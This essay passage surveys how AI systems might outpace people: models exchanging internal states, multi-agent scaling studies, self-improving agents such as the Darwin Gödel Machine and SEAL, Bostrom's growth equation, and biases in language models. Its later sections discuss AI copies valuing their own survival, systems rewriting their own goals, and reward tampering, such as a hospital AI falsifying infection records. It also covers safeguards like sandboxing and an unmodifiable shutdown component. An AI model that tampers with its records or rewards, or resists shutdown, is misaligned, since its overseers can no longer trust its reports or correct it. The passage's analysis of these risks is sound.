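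These figures are for capacity, and a state can contain far less information. A model that reads the same tokens computes the same state, apart from rounding errors. There are at most 2^1,760 different inputs of 100 tokens, so a state computed from 100 tokens can't carry more than 1,760 bits, however many numbers it contains. A copy of the model that received those tokens could compute the state itself. Sending the state saves the copy that work, and should help most when the sender has read a great deal and would otherwise pass on only a short summary.

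### Pooling what copies learn

Hinton's argument is about learning. Suppose n copies of a network start with the same weights w, study different examples, and each calculate a change to the weights. All of them can then adopt the average change:

new w = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

If copies of a network each take one ordinary training step on the same number of examples, the average of their changes is exactly the step one network would have taken on all the examples. Every copy benefits from the others' examples without anyone having to put the lessons into words. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a change that improved one brain would have no matching place in another.

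Developers already use this method to train large models, by spreading the examples over many processors. If a model has a trillion weights, each set of changes the processors exchange, at one byte per weight, comes to 8 trillion bits. A person speaking at 39 bits a second would need about 6,500 years to recite it. But a thousand copies don't learn a thousand times as fast as one, because averaging their changes produces a single, more reliable step, and the next step can't begin until that one is finished.

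The method also fails if the copies drift too far apart before they pool their changes. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two weights and should output 4. One copy learns the weights 4 and 1, and another learns 1 and 4. Both produce the right answer, but averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25. Copies therefore have to pool their changes often, which standard instances can't do because their weights stay fixed while they work.

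### Why agents still write to each other

Deployed AI agents communicate only in natural language, according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026). Text is practical because any company's model can read it, and so can a person trying to find out what went wrong. To have two models exchange internal states instead, a developer needs access to the internals of both, which in practice often means using models whose weights anyone can download.

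Text is slow, though, because the sender has to write the message token by token and the receiver has to process it again. Researchers have tried several alternatives. In CIPHER, a method Liu describes, the sender passes on a blend of all the tokens it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If it assigns a 55% probability to one suspect being guilty and 45% to another, the receiver gets a mixture of both names instead of only the first. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender passes its hidden states through a small trained network that adapts them for the receiver.

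Other methods send the keys and values that a model stores as it reads. These generally need some kind of translation between different models, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. If the stored record is half a gigabyte, a connection of 10 billion bits a second can carry it in 0.4 seconds. A model writing 78 tokens a second would produce 31 tokens in that time, so sending the record between machines in one data centre could be quicker than writing a short paragraph.

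The reported gains are substantial. When agents shared their stored records in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the last agent in the chain wrote 29.1% fewer tokens on average than when it received text, apparently because it no longer continued the others' long written arguments. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, report better accuracy and 8.5 times the speed of text in early experiments. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, mixed one model's keys and values with another's in fixed proportions, without any training. The best results were 8.6 percentage points above a single model's, and the receiver started its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

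Better answers don't prove that the models communicated. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the sender's message with one the same sender had produced for a different problem in the same test. Any remaining effect could not have come from information about the current problem. They used two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and harder mathematics (MATH-500). The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with sending no message.

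| Test and model | Message about another problem | Further effect of the right message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 billion weights | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion weights | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| MATH-500, 4 billion weights | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |

More than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem, so part of the benefit may come from the extra computation the exchange adds. On GSM8K, the messages seemed to have little effect on the smaller model because a harmful effect and a useful one nearly cancelled out. The larger model's GSM8K results come from 60 problems, so they could easily be due to chance. Zhang and Emu also cite work in which compressed records did as well as full ones on several tests, so the size of a message is a poor guide to its value.

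Direct exchange is also hard to deploy and supervise. The method in *HyLaT* (2026), which mixes text with internal states, doesn't run on vLLM, a standard program for serving models, so its developers couldn't test it with large groups or on long tasks. They also couldn't reliably interpret the internal messages. Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee the agents, and direct exchange for intermediate steps between closely linked models when time is short.

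### Free riders and superorganisms

Fast communication doesn't stop group members from wanting different things. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups of selfish people find it hard to achieve even the aims they share. Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to an industry of 1,000 equal firms, and lobbying for it would cost $100,000. Each firm would gain only $10,000, so none has a reason to pay, although together they would gain a hundred times the cost. In an industry of ten firms, each would gain $1 million, so any one of them could pay the full cost of lobbying and still profit.

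If a group has n equal members, and a contribution brings the whole group a benefit B at a cost C to the contributor, a selfish member contributes only when B/n is greater than C. A member that cared about the whole group would contribute whenever B is greater than C, however many members there were. Sotala thought engineers could give digital minds this attitude, and that copies with no self-interest and a single set of goals would "co-operate perfectly" without needing contracts, police or supervisors to stop them cheating.

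He took one version of the idea from Carl Shulman (2010), who described a "superorganism" of uploads copied from one person. A member may accept its own deletion as long as other copies survive, so it will make large sacrifices for the rest. Bostrom and Shulman later pointed out that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to regulate their production or give up on one vote per person.

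Minds that want exactly the same thing would cooperate perfectly, almost by definition, but identical minds may not want the same thing. Suppose two instances of one model are both told to "get the best price for your client", and one works for the buyer while the other works for the seller. "Your client" refers to a different person for each instance, so they are opponents. Similarly, if each of a thousand copies wants itself to survive, they have a thousand different goals, and a shortage of processors would bring them into conflict. Shulman's uploads avoid this conflict only because they care about the survival of copies in general.

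Being identical can help even selfish copies cooperate, but only under strict conditions. Suppose two copies get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, but if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will always do better by cheating, so two such copies get 1 point each. If they realise that they will both make the same choice, each can expect 3 points from cooperating and only 1 from cheating. But copies in use have usually read different things and received different instructions, so neither can be sure that the other will reason as it does.

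Copies of an AI system that share a goal may still disagree about how to achieve it if they have seen different evidence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that groups of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, and that some of these failures can be more common among agents. Most of the failures it selects come from unreliability, but it also covers agents that competently pursue their own goals in ways that harm the group. The main advantage over a human organisation seems to be that a developer can give every copy the same goal with almost no effort or expense, while a firm has to pay, persuade and supervise its staff. That advantage depends on the developer choosing goals that don't refer to the copy itself or to its particular client.

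### When does a group beat one agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four kinds of group. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, they reported to an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work and checks the results. In the third, they debated among themselves, and in the fourth, they both debated and reported to an orchestrator. Groups and single agents had the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

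| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

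The last two columns show changes relative to the single agent's success rate, so the best groups raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of group, the groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

Financial analysis divides easily into parts. One agent can study company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A group had one agent look up the recipe, another check the stores and a third craft the wall, though only the third had useful work to do. The group spent much of its budget on messages, although the task required hardly any.

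Kim and colleagues also found that groups of agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This finding held up best in their statistical checks, but it isn't a firm rule. In office work, the best groups still improved on a single agent's 62.9% success rate. Groups with an orchestrator did catch some mistakes, leaving out necessary information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents.

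Conversation grows faster than the group does. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, taken by a group of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts that ten agents would take about 157 turns, compared with the 7.2 that a single agent actually took. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent has about 670 per turn and the group has only 31, barely enough for a sentence or two. The formula is based on smaller groups, so the ten-agent figure is an extrapolation, but a group that takes more turns on a fixed budget has fewer tokens for each one.

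The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out much of the advantage of copying, because a company with spare processors can give each new copy a full budget. We can therefore use the results to decide whether to divide a given amount of computing among several agents, but we can learn little from them about what a group could do with ten times as much. The agents also had to put all their reasoning into text, and Kim and colleagues think that exchanging internal states directly could change how groups scale.

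Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 1,600 traces (complete records of a group's work) from seven widely used multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Poor system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop, accounted for 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it or didn't ask about an unclear request. The remaining 23.5% came from missing or faulty checks of the result.

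Most of these failures would remain even if the agents could exchange thoughts perfectly. The failure rates come from older models such as GPT-4o, so current systems probably do better, but a stronger model doesn't by itself fix a badly divided task. Neither group of researchers tested human teams on the same work, so their results can't show whether agents cooperate better than people.

More recent work still finds that coordination takes more resources as groups get large. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its name from Fred Brooks's book about why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In its tests, groups of agents built applications. Token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight and rose as groups grew beyond that. This result doesn't show whether larger groups built better applications.

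A large group of agents could send fewer messages if its members didn't all write to one another. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 possible pairs. The agents could instead work in teams of ten, with each team reporting to its own orchestrator. Those 100 orchestrators would report to ten others, which would report to one at the top. This structure needs only 1,110 links. But each orchestrator has to condense what ten others told it before passing it up, so a detail that matters may never reach the top.

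## Can an AI improve its own design?

Self-modification could make an artificial mind itself more capable, whereas more copies and better teamwork leave each copy as capable as before. If a mind rewrites itself and the new version is better at rewriting, it can make changes that the old version could not, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Sotala notes that people have done something like this by inventing tools and forms of organisation that help them invent more, but that the core of the human brain has stayed the same.

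A system built on a language model could change itself in four ways. It could edit the code around the model, which includes the model's instructions and the tools it can use. It could change the model's weights. It could design a successor, a new model that developers then train from scratch. It could also change its own goals by changing its instructions, its weights or the design of its successor.

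Sotala's proposals were better algorithms, new mental modules and changed motivation. The table shows where each one fits.

| What the system changes | Example | Sotala's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tools around the model | An agent writes itself a better tool for editing files | Better algorithms, and new modules if a tool counts as one |
| Weights | A model writes the examples it then trains on | Better algorithms and new modules, in principle |
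| Successor | An agent speeds up the training of the next model | Better algorithms and new modules |
| Goals | An upload removes its own capacity for boredom | Changed motivation |

These changes differ greatly in the time and hardware they need. An agent can rewrite a tool in minutes and restore the old one if the new one fails. Training a large successor takes months and a data centre, so a system that could improve itself only in that way would depend on whoever owned the data centre.

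### Proof before every change

The theoretical ideal of a self-improving AI is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms, or starting assumptions, describe its hardware, its code, its utility function and what it knows about its environment. The utility function is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

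The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making that rewrite now would lead to higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The machine can keep searching if it leaves its code alone, so it must prove that a rewrite is better than waiting for another one. Suppose it has 100 days left and finds a rewrite that would earn 5 extra units of reward a day, or 500 in total. If it could prove that ten more days of searching would find a rewrite that earns 6 extra units a day but can't be combined with the first, waiting would earn 540, and it would not make the first change. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available in this sense, given its axioms and its initial way of searching.

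The machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory long before it found many of the proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But people often adopt changes without proof. For example, an engineer who adds a search tool to a coding agent judges the change by trying it.

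### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system started with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never changed. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that scored well and had few offspring.
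2. The model studied records of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and proposed a feature to add.
3. The parent added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted at least ten programming tasks, and more if it did well.
5. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive.

The best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real faults in Python software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. It had learned, for example, to replace part of a file instead of rewriting all of it. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

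On Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A gap like this is normal when someone picks the best of many agents on a small sample, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. With 50 tasks, chance alone moves a score of about 30% by six or seven points.

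Progress tapered off quickly in a comparison where the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. Progress also suffered when each agent built only on the latest version. In the main run on SWE-bench, two agents that scored worse than their parents still had descendants that outperformed every earlier agent.

The improvements also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The same code changes therefore added about 40 percentage points with one model and 10 with the other, which is good evidence that nobody could have proved their value in advance from the code alone.

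The system could improve how it used its underlying model but not the model itself. Zhang and colleagues could in principle have let the agents rewrite the scripts that train the model, but left that for future work because of the computing it would need. One run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed procedure, written by researchers, for deciding what to improve. That works for programming because changing an agent's code is itself a programming task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own code.

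Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program and let the system edit both. They ran it five times on each set of tasks and reported the median. On the full Polyglot programming benchmark, the median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's.

They also tried it on two tasks outside programming. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The system's accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, but it started at zero only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. A fairer comparison is the 63% scored by an existing reviewing agent designed by people. The other task was to write reward functions, the formulas that set a simulated robot's goal while it learns. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from directly rewarding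 what the test measured.

The old system scored zero on both tasks in the median run. However, when researchers rewrote its fixed procedure for each task, it reached 59% and 0.348, which were not statistically significantly different from the new system's results. The new system's main achievement was that it did not need researchers to do this rewriting.

Some of what it learned was about improvement in general. It gave itself a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. The researchers then moved agents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. These agents produced much better graders within 50 attempts, whereas the original agent had made almost no progress. The researchers say this does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The underlying models were again frozen, and the tasks and tests never changed.

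Other successors vary the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces all this work back to Schmidhuber and notes that a practical version was not possible until there were capable language-model agents.

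### A model that trains on its own notes

Changing a model's weights is harder, because nobody can rewrite them line by line like a program. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, SEAL, in which a model instead writes its own training material, called a "self-edit".

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights read a short passage and listed facts that followed from it. The researchers used low-rank adaptation to train a copy of the model on this list, then asked the copy questions without showing it the passage. They kept the lists that led to the best answers and trained the model to write more like them. After two rounds, the model had become better at writing its own training material.

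| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own untrained notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and notes by the SEAL model | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage, learning to write better notes added 7.3 points. With 200 passages, it added 2.8 points, while using the model's own notes at all added 8.8. So most of the benefit in the larger test came from restating the material, which the model could do before it learned anything about changing itself.

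A second experiment used puzzles from an early version of the ARC benchmark. A much smaller model chose how to vary the examples it trained on and how fast to learn from them. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before it had practised making them. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings a person had found, and those settings scored 100%.

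The model gradually forgot what it had learned from earlier passages as it trained on new ones. Each self-edit also took 30–45 seconds to test, because the researchers had to train and examine a changed model. Two rounds of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take four to six hours if the tests ran one after another.

SEAL changes its weights only in a limited sense. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In both studies, however, the model chose only the training data and a few settings, and people decided how these would update the weights.

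### Improving the next model

An AI can also help to build its successor by making the programs and chips behind it more efficient. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the company's coding agent of the same name, which does this by trial and selection. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for more proposals.

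Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also reported that a better way of assigning jobs to machines had recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. For a 23% speedup to save 1%, the Gemini calculation must have taken up about a twentieth of training time. By Amdahl's law, even making it instantaneous would cut training time by only around 5%.

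A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, the agent had also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a task that had taken people months. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a similar system at Meta made various calculations 1.25 to 17 times as fast. But the comparison was with standard PyTorch code, which leaves more room for improvement than code that experts have tuned.

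The method doesn't depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. But all of these systems need a test that scores every attempt automatically, and people have to supply it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. People may spend much longer deciding what to search for than the two days the search takes.

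### How much of AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. The company was reporting on its own models, and it has a commercial interest in how capable they appear.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

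That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean that AI research became 52 times as fast. The human figure is the time needed to reach a modest target, not the best a person could do. The result also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Google's engineers had already worked hard on Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve reduced its training time by 1%.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

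Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

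To test research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because every example came from a human mistake, these figures don't show whether Claude has better judgement than researchers overall. The increase does suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, if one Claude model is a fair judge of another.

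Public benchmarks also show rapid gains. In CORE-Bench, an AI model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. But the test doesn't require choosing a research question, and Anthropic finds that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

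Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people had to do only the 5% of the work that sets direction, and the rest took no time, research could be up to 20 times as fast. But some of the rest will still take time. If half of a project's time goes to running experiments on scarce chips, better ideas and faster coding can at most double its speed, unless they also reduce the computing each experiment needs. Checking also takes time, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

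### Bostrom's equation

Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how quickly the next improvement becomes harder to find. Bostrom expressed this as an equation in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

"Optimisation power" here means the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, not Yudkowsky's measure in bits. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. While people do most of the design work, the amount of effort applied hardly depends on the system's intelligence. The system reaches what Bostrom calls the "crossover" when it starts to contribute most of the effort.

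After the crossover, a simple assumption is that effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I. With suitable units, the equation becomes

dI/dt = I / R

where R is recalcitrance and dI/dt is the rate at which I grows. The result depends on how R changes as I grows. Suppose that I and R both start at 1 and that time runs in years.

If R stays at 1, the rate of growth always equals I. A system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so intelligence grows exponentially (I = e^t).

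If R rises in proportion to I, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra effort. The rate stays at 1, so growth is linear, with I = 1 + t.

If R falls as 1/I, then I grows at a rate of I². This means 1/I falls by 1 a year, since its rate of change is −(dI/dt)/I² = −1. Because 1/I starts at 1, it equals 1 − t after t years. So I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year.

| Time | Constant recalcitrance | Recalcitrance rises with I | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I |
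|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.65 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 2.46 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 years | 2.69 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 5 years | 148 | 6 | No finite value |

When recalcitrance falls as 1/I, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion. Physical limits would eventually end this growth too. Recalcitrance could also rise faster than intelligence. If it rose with the square of I, the system's intelligence would reach only 3.3 after five years, and each further gain would take longer than the last.

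The equation organises the argument but can't settle it, because nobody has measured recalcitrance. It also needs a scale for intelligence. Assuming that effort is proportional to I defines one, on which a system with twice the I does twice as much design work, but no benchmark uses this scale. Exponential growth in design work could appear as a straight line on an index, or as a flattening curve on a test capped at 100%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark scores are therefore little evidence of which case applies.

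Past progress in algorithms is a possible guide to how much an AI could improve its own design. Sotala cites a standard problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The speed of the algorithms therefore doubled roughly every year, and that of the hardware every 18 months. Better algorithms also made another class of planning problems about 30,000 times as fast to solve between 1991 and 2008, doubling the speed about every 14 months.

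These examples show that software can improve enormously without new hardware, but not that recalcitrance was constant. If the research effort behind the algorithms grew over those years while the doubling time stayed the same, each doubling must have taken more work than the one before. The examples were also chosen because they were impressive. Epoch AI's figure for the falling cost of AI performance is more relevant to language models, but it combines the effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips.

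### Can anyone edit learned weights?

According to Sotala, self-modification requires a mind to understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. In the most successful experiments, the systems edited things people can read, such as Python code, chip designs and written instructions. Google DeepMind counts the readability of AlphaEvolve's code as an advantage.

The role of any one weight in a neural network depends on millions of others, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zweiger and colleagues mention methods that try to find the weights that store a particular fact and change only those. But facts are connected, so a model edited to name a new head of a company may still give the old name when asked who signs the company's accounts.

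Improving a model by trial and error on one weight at a time would take too long. With a trillion weights and a minute per test, trying one change to each weight would take 1.9 million years. Training avoids this because backpropagation calculates the adjustments to all the weights at once. Developers can therefore improve a model without understanding how it works, and the model itself could do the same. Sotala's condition is too strict if it means that nothing can improve itself without understanding its own workings.

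A digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each one differently and delete those that turned out worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine does something similar with code. But tests reveal only the problems they are designed to detect. And even if a changed copy passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at a 95% confidence level. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

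New mental modules have the least evidence of anything on Sotala's list. His most striking example, from Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. A mind with a codic cortex would recognise just as immediately that two programs do the same thing in different ways. Language models have become good at code by training on a lot of it, without anyone designing such a module. In the experiments described here, no system designed a new module inside its own network. The closest equivalents were the tools that agents wrote for themselves.

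### Changing what the system wants

A system that can rewrite itself might also change its goals, by accident or on purpose. An agent that judges each change by its present goals has a reason to keep them, because a successor with different goals would probably achieve less of what the agent wants now. But it can keep its goals only if it can tell which changes would affect them. The weights that hold a model's knowledge also shape what it tries to do, so training it on new facts could change its goals in a way that no test of those facts would detect.

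Another danger is wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. Sotala imagines an upload that is distressed by the deaths of its friends and gives itself the delusion that they are still alive. Afterwards it may not want to repair itself, because it would see nothing wrong.

Whether a system would do this on purpose depends on its exact goal. Suppose a hospital's AI could alter its own records so that they always showed no infections. If its goal is to have fewer infections, it should reject the change, since patients would still fall ill, but if its goal is for the records to show fewer infections, the change is a perfect solution. Even a Gödel machine could do this, because its usual goal is to maximise the reward signal it receives. If it could prove that a rewrite would help it take control of the signal, the proof would be valid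 and it would make the change.

Sotala suggests two precautions. A mind could try to prove that a change leaves its goals intact, though the proof would face the same difficulties as the Gödel machine's other proofs, or it could test modified copies thoroughly before adopting the change. As a simpler safeguard, the experimenters kept the tests outside the code that their agents could edit. They also ran the agents in isolated environments. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they recorded every change and reported no sign of harmful behaviour in its agents.

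Zhang and colleagues nevertheless warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation. If every change had a 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault that the tests missed, a line of 80 changes would have a 55% chance of introducing at least one such fault. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the system a part that it can't modify, which would evaluate the rest and could shut the system down. That might work for an agent that edits its own tools, but an agent that designed a successor from scratch would also have to build this part into the successor.

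## Does an AI escape human biases and fatigue?

A machine that couldn't redesign itself might still reason better than people by lacking some of their faults. Sotala traces human errors to three sources.

One cause of human bias is limited computing power. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. Someone asked to predict a company's growth over the next five years may consider only its past growth and overlook a good reason why that growth should stop. Overconfidence and hindsight bias (the feeling that past events were predictable) tend to be weaker in people with higher general intelligence. Sotala takes this as a sign that a shortage of processing power causes at least some errors.

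People also tend to model every other mind on their own, ascribing human ways of thinking to God or to an AI even when told not to. They can misjudge themselves in a similar way, since calm people often overestimate how well they will control themselves when upset. Sotala adds that an AGI may have a similar handicap, because it might start out with no good model of people.

False beliefs can be socially useful, because someone who is sure of success wins allies more easily. People may also invent reasons for a view that began as an emotional reaction. Sotala thought a mind without this habit could be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories.

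### When ignoring information helps

Sotala also cites a 2009 article by Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, subtitled "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences". They argue that a simple rule that ignores most of the available information can predict better than a method that uses all of it. Apart from pure chance, a method's average squared error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far off a method's estimates are on average, and variance is how much they would change with a different sample of data. A complicated method usually has less bias but more variance, because it also fits the random variation in its sample.

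Suppose a shop wants to estimate the long-run weekly sales of each of its products. The products' true averages have a standard deviation of 5, and each product's sales vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 10. After two weeks, a product's own average has an expected squared error of 100/2, or 50. A manager who takes the shortcut of using the average of all products for each one has an expected squared error of only 25. After ten weeks, the error of the product's own average falls to 10, and the shortcut becomes the less accurate method.

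A mind with time to calculate could combine the two estimates and do better than either, with an error of about 17 after two weeks. But it would have to know how much the products differ, and in an unfamiliar situation it might have to guess. So extra computing power doesn't necessarily mean a mind should drop its short cuts. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a model's biases by how well they work in the world.

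This defence doesn't cover every bias. For example, people can give different answers to the same question when its wording changes, and it is hard to see what they gain from this.

### Framing, anchoring and doing nothing

In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated a framing effect by asking people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

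Results for language models conflict. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 models in which framing affected the answers of conversational models but not those of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on six biases and found that reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. Framing affected their answers in the opposite direction to people's.

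Models' training data may also include descriptions of the famous experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option almost every time under both wordings, and showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the effect. This result comes from very few scenarios, but it is a reason to be careful with tests that use textbook examples.

Kraishan's scenarios came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger benchmark with 30,000 tests of 30 biases. In one test, a manager has to decide what share of a resource to allocate. Some prompts begin with the question of whether the share should be more than 74%. If this arbitrary number pulls the model's answer towards 74%, the model shows anchoring. Of Kraishan's six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people,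 and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. However, GPT-5.1 wrote only about 118 tokens of reasoning per answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most about 620, so the experiment didn't test the effect of much longer reasoning.

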